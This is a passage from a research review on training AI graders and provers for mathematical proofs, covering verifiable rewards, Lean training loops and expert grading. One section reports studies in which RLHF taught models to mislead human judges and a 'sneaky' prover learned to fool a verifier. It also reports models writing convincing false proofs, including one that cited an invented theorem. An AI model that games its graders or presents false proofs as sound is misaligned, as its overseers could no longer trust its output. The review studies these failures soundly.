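Each trained grader did best on proofs like those it had trained on. The grader trained on human grades did worse than the base model on the other set, while the one trained mainly on model grades did better on both. That grader had seven times as many examples, from a wider range of problems and prompts, so variety may matter more here than who gives the grades. The second test has only 238 proofs, and the *ProofVerifier* team made it, so it may suit their grader. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested their grader on unfamiliar proofs, where it kept part of its advantage over the base model.

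Kong and colleagues tested more detailed feedback. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end, separated fatal errors from fixable ones and suggested corrections. The researchers trained a model with 35 billion weights on about 2,000 of these annotations. A second model scored the trained model's critiques by comparing them with the expert's, and its scores matched experts' own assessments 96.7% of the time. The second model can penalise a missed error, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't do, but it needs an expert's annotation of every proof.

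They added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on 94 new proofs. The score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, and all three are percentages.

| Version of the grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
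| Reward for the verdict and the critique | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More annotated proofs added | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accepts only if eight checks all agree | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 at highest effort, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict added 2.6 points, which on 94 proofs is only two or three verdicts. The repaired proofs made a much larger difference. To produce them, the researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the revisions, and about 1,200 passed. This is close to training on corrections like Lackenby's, with the expert supplying the idea for a repair and a model writing it out.

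The repairs may have helped simply by adding correct proofs to the training set. Most of the annotated proofs were wrong, so the grader had learnt to reject too much, and correct proofs from any source might have corrected this. The grader's lead over GPT-5.5 also needs some caution, because its training set may have included other proofs of the same problems.

In all three projects, the researchers trained better graders but didn't use them as a reward for a proof-writing model. DeepSeek's work remains the main evidence for that step, and DeepSeek didn't isolate the experts' contribution.

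### How closely graders agree with experts

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-GradingBench, a common test of graders built from Google DeepMind's preparation for the 2025 olympiad. Experts had graded many models' attempts at 30 hard problems on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. The benchmark contains 1,000 of these attempts, split roughly equally among four classes from correct to incorrect.

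Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who trained small verifiers on labels from Lean, used a simpler version of the task, where the grader only decides whether a proof is fully correct. They averaged the grader's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a grader that accepts every proof scores 50%. Their best small verifier reached 71.8% after a longer training run. Four commercial models with no special training for the task scored between 80.7% and 85.4% in October 2026. A company with a model that strong already has a grader that agrees with experts most of the time, and experts' grades would have to improve on it to be worth their cost. The companies don't disclose whether they used such grades to train these models.

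Graders can also agree with experts about which proofs are better but give grades that are too high overall. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader that receives a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between this grader's grades and human grades, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a DeepSeek model with the same instructions to grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the harder half of Google DeepMind's proof benchmark. The model's average grade was 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human experts. A stricter way of combining the model's grades lowered its average to 57.7%.

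A correlation can't reveal this kind of generosity, because adding the same amount to every grade doesn't change the correlation. Adding a constant also wouldn't harm training with group relative policy optimisation, since each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Grading particular wrong proofs too generously does harm training, because it makes the model more likely to produce those proofs.

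NVIDIA's system had that problem at the 2026 olympiad. Its own verifiers estimated a total of about 32 points, and so did a jury of three other companies' models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). The official graders gave 30, and the whole difference came from two problems, which they gave one point each. The jury was not used in the competition run, so its agreement with the verifiers suggests that different companies' models overlook some of the same errors. Adding another company's model to the panel might therefore not have helped the automatic labelling rule, which depends on at least one analysis finding the flaw.

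Research mathematics will be harder to grade than competition problems, for people as well as models. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to score models' answers to research-level questions from 0 to 3. Mathematicians who scored the same answer agreed exactly 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. The sample was small, and exact agreement is harder on a four-point scale than on the two-way verdicts of the Open Proof Corpus. Even so, a verifier trained on one mathematician's scores would often disagree with another mathematician. A developer would have to pay for several expert scores per proof to tell the verifier's mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion.

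## How far models improve without expert corrections

Experts' grades and repairs are expensive, so a developer has to ask what a model would have learned without them. The third premise of the feedback loop also depends on the answer. Much of a model's mathematical training uses verifiable rewards, which are based on known answers or checks in Lean, so no expert has to read the model's work.

### Rewards from known answers

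In early 2025 DeepSeek showed how far a model could improve through simple checks of its final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a trial version, R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of how good the reasoning was.

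Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's solutions grew much longer and it began to recheck its steps, although training did not directly reward either change. Each update used 512 attempts, so the program checked about 5.3 million. Experts spending ten minutes on each attempt would have needed almost 900,000 hours to check them all.

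DeepSeek concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Leading models have since solved problems far harder than those in school competitions, but this kind of training is still the baseline for judging whether expert corrections add anything.

People still contributed a good deal. They wrote the questions and answers, and the model's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had generated. DeepSeek thinks this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from.

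Human-style examples helped the released model, R1, more with following instructions than with mathematics. Because R1-Zero's output was hard to read, DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples in a more conversational style. An early version of R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, and further training raised R1's score to 79.8%. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, the early version of R1 71.7% and the final model 83.3%.

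For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of updates. Proofs in ordinary language also lack a reliable check.

### Gains from random rewards

When a model improves after training on feedback, the feedback may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table combines the gains in the paper's current abstract with those in its first version.

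| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards are as likely to follow a wrong attempt as a right one, so the model can't learn from them which answers are right. The researchers trace the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Over many updates, this can favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers in which it did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, often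 gained nothing from such rewards.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model could not complete a single problem.

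They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewards for right answers steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards made its training unstable and did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its arithmetic.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the standard chat template, since the untrained model scored much higher when Wu and colleagues left the template out. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar doubt about several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardised ones.

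Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that this study found gains outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

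*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. It used synthetic problems and a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, whose developers had published checkpoints from many stages of training. With checkpoints from early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. With later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. With checkpoints from after the developers switched to a curated mixture of higher-quality and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

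In one test, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model, from just before and just after that switch, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Because the training material was the same, the difference must have come from the models.

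Another test replaced the problems with random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The prompts contained no mathematics, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The averages were far lower than the best runs, so random rewards are not a practical way to train a model.

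The experiments show that a higher score alone is weak evidence that expert corrections helped a model. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematicians' grades and its score rises by 20 points. To test whether the mathematicians' judgement contributed, the developer could train a second copy of the original model with the same grades shuffled among the proofs. If both copies improve equally on new problems, the experts' judgement made no difference.

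### What a base model can do with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that were out of its reach before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model succeeds on a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is

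1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0 on the other. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and a Llama model with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version.

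A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right final answer by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions. Among the hardest grade-school problems each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model already assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

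By contrast, a Qwen model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while learning from a stronger model can add new abilities. If so, an expert's correction could be valuable because it comes from outside the model.

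Several papers dispute the first half of that conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and argues that the training does promote correct reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that greater reliability alone can let a model solve new problems. If a model gets each step of a 50-step solution right 80% of the time, its chance of completing the solution is about 1 in 70,000, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, without it learning any new kind of step, the chance becomes 7.7% per attempt, and at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

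Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to the length of the training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. On two harder benchmarks, the score with one attempt per problem rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 passes, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

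The researchers attribute the loss to training effort spent on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem can't extend the range of problems it can solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their set-up gives a failed attempt a reward of −1, so the model can learn even when every attempt fails, which it couldn't do with a method that only compares attempts within a group.

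Other work supports the more sceptical view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, because training settles on a wrong approach before a right one turns up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), offers the plausible compromise that training mostly sharpens skills on problems the model already solves but may produce new skills on problems just within its reach.

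*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what outside help adds. The researchers let a student model make 256 attempts at each training problem, then picked ten problems it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it never solved. A teacher model wrote careful solutions to these 20, and the student learned to imitate them before going through reinforcement learning. The researchers did this three times, so each student saw about 60 solutions.

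Across five models and three benchmarks, the method raised the score for 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also changed which problems the student practised on, so the solutions may not account for all of the gain.

This is the most encouraging result for expert corrections, because a mathematician could write 60 solutions in a few weeks. It also suggests using corrections on problems the model can't solve however often it tries, since that is where they add most. But the teacher was a language model, and models have learned poorly from people's solutions in their original form, so Mendes and colleagues had to have a model rewrite those solutions first.

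### Training on proofs that Lean accepts

Formal proofs are the most literal case of AI-assisted mathematics improving the AI that produced it. The cycle has four steps:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. A prover, a model trained to write formal proofs, attempts them.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the developer keeps the successful ones.
4. The prover trains on the successes and tries again, including on problems it failed before.

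Google DeepMind's AlphaProof ran this cycle on a very large scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a prover with 3 billion parameters that first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib, the main Lean library. A version of Gemini turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, many times more than people had formalised.

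Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this was less of a problem because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. If the translation leaves out "greater than 3", the statement is false, since p² − 1 is 3 when p = 2, but AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it.

AlphaProof's main training took the equivalent of about 20 days on 4,000 of Google's AI chips. As training progressed, it solved more problems it had not trained on and needed less searching to do so. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with a short search, more than earlier versions could solve with a vastly longer one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard,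 though this took days of computation.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran a second training cycle while it worked on each one. It generated simpler, more general and otherwise related versions of the problem, updated its weights by training on its attempts at them, and returned to the original, all without corrections from a mathematician. This raised its success rate by about 15 percentage points on both past olympiad problems and Putnam problems, compared with a long search alone.

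Open provers use the same cycle with fewer resources. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-Prover learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, and how Goedel-Prover then repeated the cycle with better results. Kim and Yun, who also used Lean's checks of individual steps, compared the two provers. Goedel-Prover solved 56.9% of MiniF2F's competition problems with 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48%. The improvement did not carry over to ProofNet's undergraduate problems, where Goedel-Prover scored 15.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 16%.

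Goedel-Prover's successor, which scored over 80% on MiniF2F, has helped to train a different model. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a 2025 study done at Amazon, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai used it to write about 120,000 correct proofs and trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, on them. They gave Qwen3-8B eight turns at each MiniF2F problem, with Lean's error messages after every turn. Its score rose from 6% to 38.9%, but it made little use of the messages and did better with eight independent attempts than with eight turns.

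The researchers therefore trained it to build proofs in stages and to recover from errors. They made about 27,000 examples, each with a faulty proof, Lean's response and a repair. In roughly 15,000 of these, the mistakes came from real failed attempts, and in the other 12,000 a language model inserted them. The score rose to 50.4%, and to 58.6% when the model was given only its latest attempt and Lean's latest message instead of the whole history. With four such runs per problem, the score reached 68.9%.

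The trained model fixed many more genuine errors than before, but the error examples may not account for the whole gain, because the last stage of training also included more practice on correct proofs. Each error example contained a mistake, an explanation and a repair, as an expert's correction does, and software supplied all three. To add to what software can supply for proofs in Lean, a mathematician's correction would have to contain more than the location of an error and a way to fix it.

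### Large AI-written libraries as training data

AI systems now write formal proofs far longer than these. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise its proof, estimated that this would take about 100 person-years, according to *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking* in Communications of the ACM. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof that dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

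AlphaProof's use of Mathlib shows how a developer could train on such a proof. Each line is an example of what to do next at a particular point in a proof, and Lean has checked it. The proof is also the result of a long search by many agents, so a model trained on it might learn to find in one attempt what took them many attempts.

No published experiment seems to measure this benefit, and Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed training a model on its proof. The benefit could be small, because much of a long formal proof is routine, and a model that can already write the routine parts has little to learn from them. Training on old proofs can also teach a model outdated syntax. When Michail Karatarakis of Radboud University had a model from the company Mistral draft Lean proofs, many needed syntax corrections, and the model seemed to have learned from older versions of Lean.

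A library is useful even if nobody trains a model on it, because later proofs can cite its definitions and lemmas. It gives a model better tools without changing the model's weights.

### Whether training on model output degrades a model

A well-known objection to training models on text that models wrote is that each generation gets worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), published in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse. If it applied to mathematics, each round of AI-written proofs would make the next model worse.

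Nobody removed the bad text between those generations, but Lean rejects wrong proofs before they reach the training set. The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much such a check can matter. The model always trained on its own attempts, and only the reward rule changed. The model improved when right answers earned the reward, became unstable when rewards were random, and got much worse when wrong answers earned the reward. Gupta and colleagues also trained entirely on proofs and explanations written by models, and their model's score rose more than sixfold in the first stage alone.

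Checking answers removes errors but does not preserve the variety of solutions. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, yet it lost solutions it could once find. This is a milder version of the loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw, since rare solutions disappear first. A developer can limit the loss by stopping training earlier or by moving on to problems the model has not yet solved. AlphaProof, for example, had 80 million statements to draw on. Experts could also help by supplying an approach that the model has stopped trying or never had.

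### What a mechanical check cannot supply

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a faulty translation of the problem about 24 requires p to be an even prime greater than 3. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about it, even that 25 divides p² − 1.

Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tests whether a program meets a formal specification. Their success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The checker worked correctly throughout, but many specifications were too weak, and the models were satisfying them without writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models revise their work, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

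Writing a faithful formal statement can take experts a long time. The Liquid Tensor Experiment used Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen. According to Tan, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem. AlphaProof's translator got about 60% of a representative set of olympiad problems right on the first try, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper. AlphaProof can still practice on an unfaithful statement by trying to prove or disprove it, but a mathematician who wants an answer to the original question needs a faithful one.

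A proof checker also can't assess which problems matter, and it accepts a pointless identity as readily as a lemma that a whole field needs. People wrote the million problems from which AlphaProof's training began, and even the variants it generated started from a problem that someone had chosen. Choosing definitions takes similar judgement. During the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a few lines of the proof seemed to require formalising a very large amount of background theory. Communications of the ACM reports that Johan Commelin, now at Utrecht University, led the work on a new foundation for that part, which was far easier to build, although Lean would have accepted either approach.

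These checks also don't reward clear explanations. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which didn't lower its reward as long as the answer was right. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the model became easier to read but performed slightly worse. AlphaProof loses a point for every command it uses, so it learns to write short proofs, which are not always the easiest to follow.

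Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Paris-Saclay, argues that formal proofs are too opaque for most scholars and has worked on software to translate them back into readable mathematics. Language models made fewer mistakes in this translation than in writing formal proofs, but still too many to be suitable for it. Mathematicians can mark where such a translation becomes hard to follow, a kind of correction that Lean can't provide.

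## How feedback can reward convincing errors

People and grading models make mistakes when they judge proofs written in ordinary language. When they miss an error, the flawed proof earns the same reward as a correct one, and training makes the model that wrote it more likely to repeat the error. Lean's exact check avoids this problem for formal proofs.

### What a model learns from a grader's mistakes

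Suppose that 30% of a model's proofs are correct, and a grader passes 95% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it passes 285 correct ones and 140 wrong ones, so about a third of the 425 rewarded proofs are wrong. If the problems get harder and only 15% of the proofs are correct, the grader passes about 143 correct proofs and 170 wrong ones. More than half of the rewarded proofs are then wrong, even though the grader's error rates on correct and wrong proofs haven't changed.

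The effect on later rounds depends on which wrong proofs the grader passes. If training simply teaches the model to write proofs just like the ones that passed, its share of correct proofs in the first example rises from 30% to 67%. If the grader misses errors at random, it still rejects 80% of the wrong proofs in the next round, and the share of rewards that go to wrong proofs falls to about 9%. But if the grader always misses the same kind of error, such as an appeal to "standard arguments" that don't apply, every wrong proof the model now writes contains that kind of error, and the grader passes them all. A third of the rewards still go to wrong proofs, and more training won't reduce that share.

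Even with this blind spot, the model more than doubles its share of correct proofs, so a real improvement can hide the problem. But the grader, which rejected 80% of wrong proofs before training, now rejects none. A developer who still relied on the accuracy measured before training would be badly misled. DeepSeek's meta-verifier wouldn't help, because it looks for invented errors, not missed ones.

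### Experiments on persuasive errors

The best-known experiment comes from outside mathematics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

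Nobody asked the models to mislead anyone. The models are now old, and a specialist with a week to check a proof would catch errors that someone with ten minutes would miss. But a developer who needs thousands of grades can't have a specialist spend a week on each proof.

Models also write convincing proofs of false statements. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems for *BrokenMath* (2025) so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. In tests on research-level questions, Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never declined to answer and instead gave convincing but wrong proofs when they could not solve a problem.

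More recent models do admit failure when the instructions offer that option. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models 200 conjectures picked at random from recent papers. The models could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved", and they left 75 unresolved after up to three attempts. The two tests measure different things, so they don't show how much the models have improved, but they do suggest that a reward should allow models to admit failure.

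*Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes a problem that can arise when a model keeps revising a proof until a grader approves it. The grader misses the same basic mistake in a whole family of candidate proofs, according to the summary in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The remedy was to take individual lemmas out of the proof and check them in a fresh context. The repeated revision doesn't change the model's weights, but training on approved proofs that contain the mistake would make it more likely in later ones.

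There is less evidence on how much this happens in training. NVIDIA's olympiad model and DeepSeekMath-V2 were both trained on feedback from graders, and automatic graders scored their proofs higher than experts did. Neither comparison shows whether training widened the gap, because that would require experts to grade the same model's proofs before and after training.

Training can also make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions to grade-school math problems from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking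 the sneaky prover's.

Only one of the two provers had to give a right answer to be rewarded, and the researchers could check this because they knew the answers. A developer has no answer key for a new research proof. The developer could train a model to write clearly on problems with known answers and hope that it also writes clearly on research problems, but an experiment on grade-school math can't show that it would.

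### How reliable expert referees are

If trained graders have blind spots, the obvious safeguard is to use a specialist. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested how well that works. The mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not published.

*First Proof* (2026) set out ten questions for its first round, in February 2026, but no formal grading scheme. The organisers soon found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one of its proofs that experts later judged incorrect. Google's system appeared to solve six problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* notes that experts disagreed about one of them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine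 that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Their proofs could contain a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, where a reader would easily miss it.

The second round was much more careful. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the 39 solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. Referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a colleague to fix the gap without checking the fix.

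The referees disagreed less than the first round might suggest. According to the editors' summaries, they were divided between "essentially flawless" and minor revisions on one solution, and between major revisions and rejection on another. In both cases they agreed on whether the solution passed, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have been the same whichever referee the editors had followed. But the referees met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, which may have brought their verdicts closer.

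Experts seem to agree less about the details. The mathematicians who graded the same answers for Schmitt and colleagues often differed by a point. They also recorded whether each answer had certain features, such as a particular kind of error or a useful idea, and their agreement ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%, depending on the feature. Training on detailed comments therefore also means training on more of one mathematician's opinions.

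The errors the referees found in the second round were often well hidden. One submission claimed a complete proof about the long-run behaviour of a random process. It cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only *almost* everywhere, and so skipped the central difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. Another submission deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.

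Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems generally worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. A grader who judged such a proof by the number of sound steps would rate it highly. We would expect proofs like these if training had rewarded convincing errors, but they aren't evidence that training caused the errors. A student who can't do the hard step may write the same kind of proof, and First Proof didn't compare models that had received different feedback.

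### Whether several models can replace an expert

A developer could use several models to check each proof, hoping that one will detect errors the others miss. Suppose that each of three models passes 20% of wrong proofs. All three will pass only 0.8% of wrong proofs if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they all make the same mistakes, which is no better than using one model.

Different models' mistakes may be correlated. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because their errors "are not independent". This is one mathematician's experience, but the grading of NVIDIA's olympiad proofs offers similar evidence, since a jury of other companies' models was about as overgenerous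 as NVIDIA's own verifiers.

Convincing errors are harder to detect when a model reviews its own work. Jenne and colleagues asked a new instance of the same model to review each of the 125 proofs and counterexamples their models proposed. The reviewing models accepted 84% of them, including all 17 from GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest model. Astra may have made no mistakes, or its reviewer may have missed the same mistakes it did. No expert checked the answers, so we can't tell which. The reviewers could also accept an answer that didn't address the intended question. Some of the counterexamples were so trivial that the people who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude them.

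*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026) provides some indirect evidence on shared errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, in five runs, and compared the definitions, postulates and earlier results cited in the proofs of each proposition. The overlap between two proofs, measured as the number of citations they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged about 0.68 between AI runs and 0.37 between AI proofs and the human text. About 40% of the AI citations were to foundations such as definitions and postulates, compared with 13% of the human ones.

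Li and colleagues compared finished models and didn't vary their training, so the study doesn't show that feedback produced this style. The style could come from pretraining, or partly from the comparison itself, since the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves such things unstated.

In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors in 9, 7 and 10 of the proofs across three runs. It failed on four propositions in two of the runs and on none in all three. If the errors had been independent, the expected number of propositions it failed on twice would have been about 0.5. Some propositions are presumably harder, and a difficult step could mislead several graders for the same reason. The newer models in the study, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made no errors, so the result provides little evidence about how they go wrong on harder mathematics.

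### More proofs than experts can read

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October 2026, about half of them unverified at the time. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts covered 372 results, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions, so a similar review of all 722 manuscripts would take more than 500 specialists.

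Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for this burden. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, c the share of correct proofs that an automatic filter passes, and w the share of wrong proofs that it passes. For every correct proof that gets through, experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)w / (pc)

proofs on average. In the earlier example, where p is 0.3, c is 0.95 and w is 0.2, this comes to about 1.5. If only 1% of the proofs are correct, it rises to nearly 22 with the same filter.

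Their remedy is to separate finding an error from confirming it. One model splits the proof into progressively smaller parts and proposes possible errors in each. Another model checks each proposed error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects a proof if at least one such error is confirmed in enough of these checks. Nie and colleagues compared this with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof, setting both methods to wrongly reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

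On First Proof solutions, voting rejected 35.9% of the wrong proofs and the new method rejected 58.0%. Training the model that confirms errors raised the new method's rate to 62.3%. The table shows how many proofs experts would have to read for each correct one at these rates.

| Share of proofs that are correct | Voting | Separate search and confirmation | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
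| 10% | 7.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 68 | 45 | 40 |

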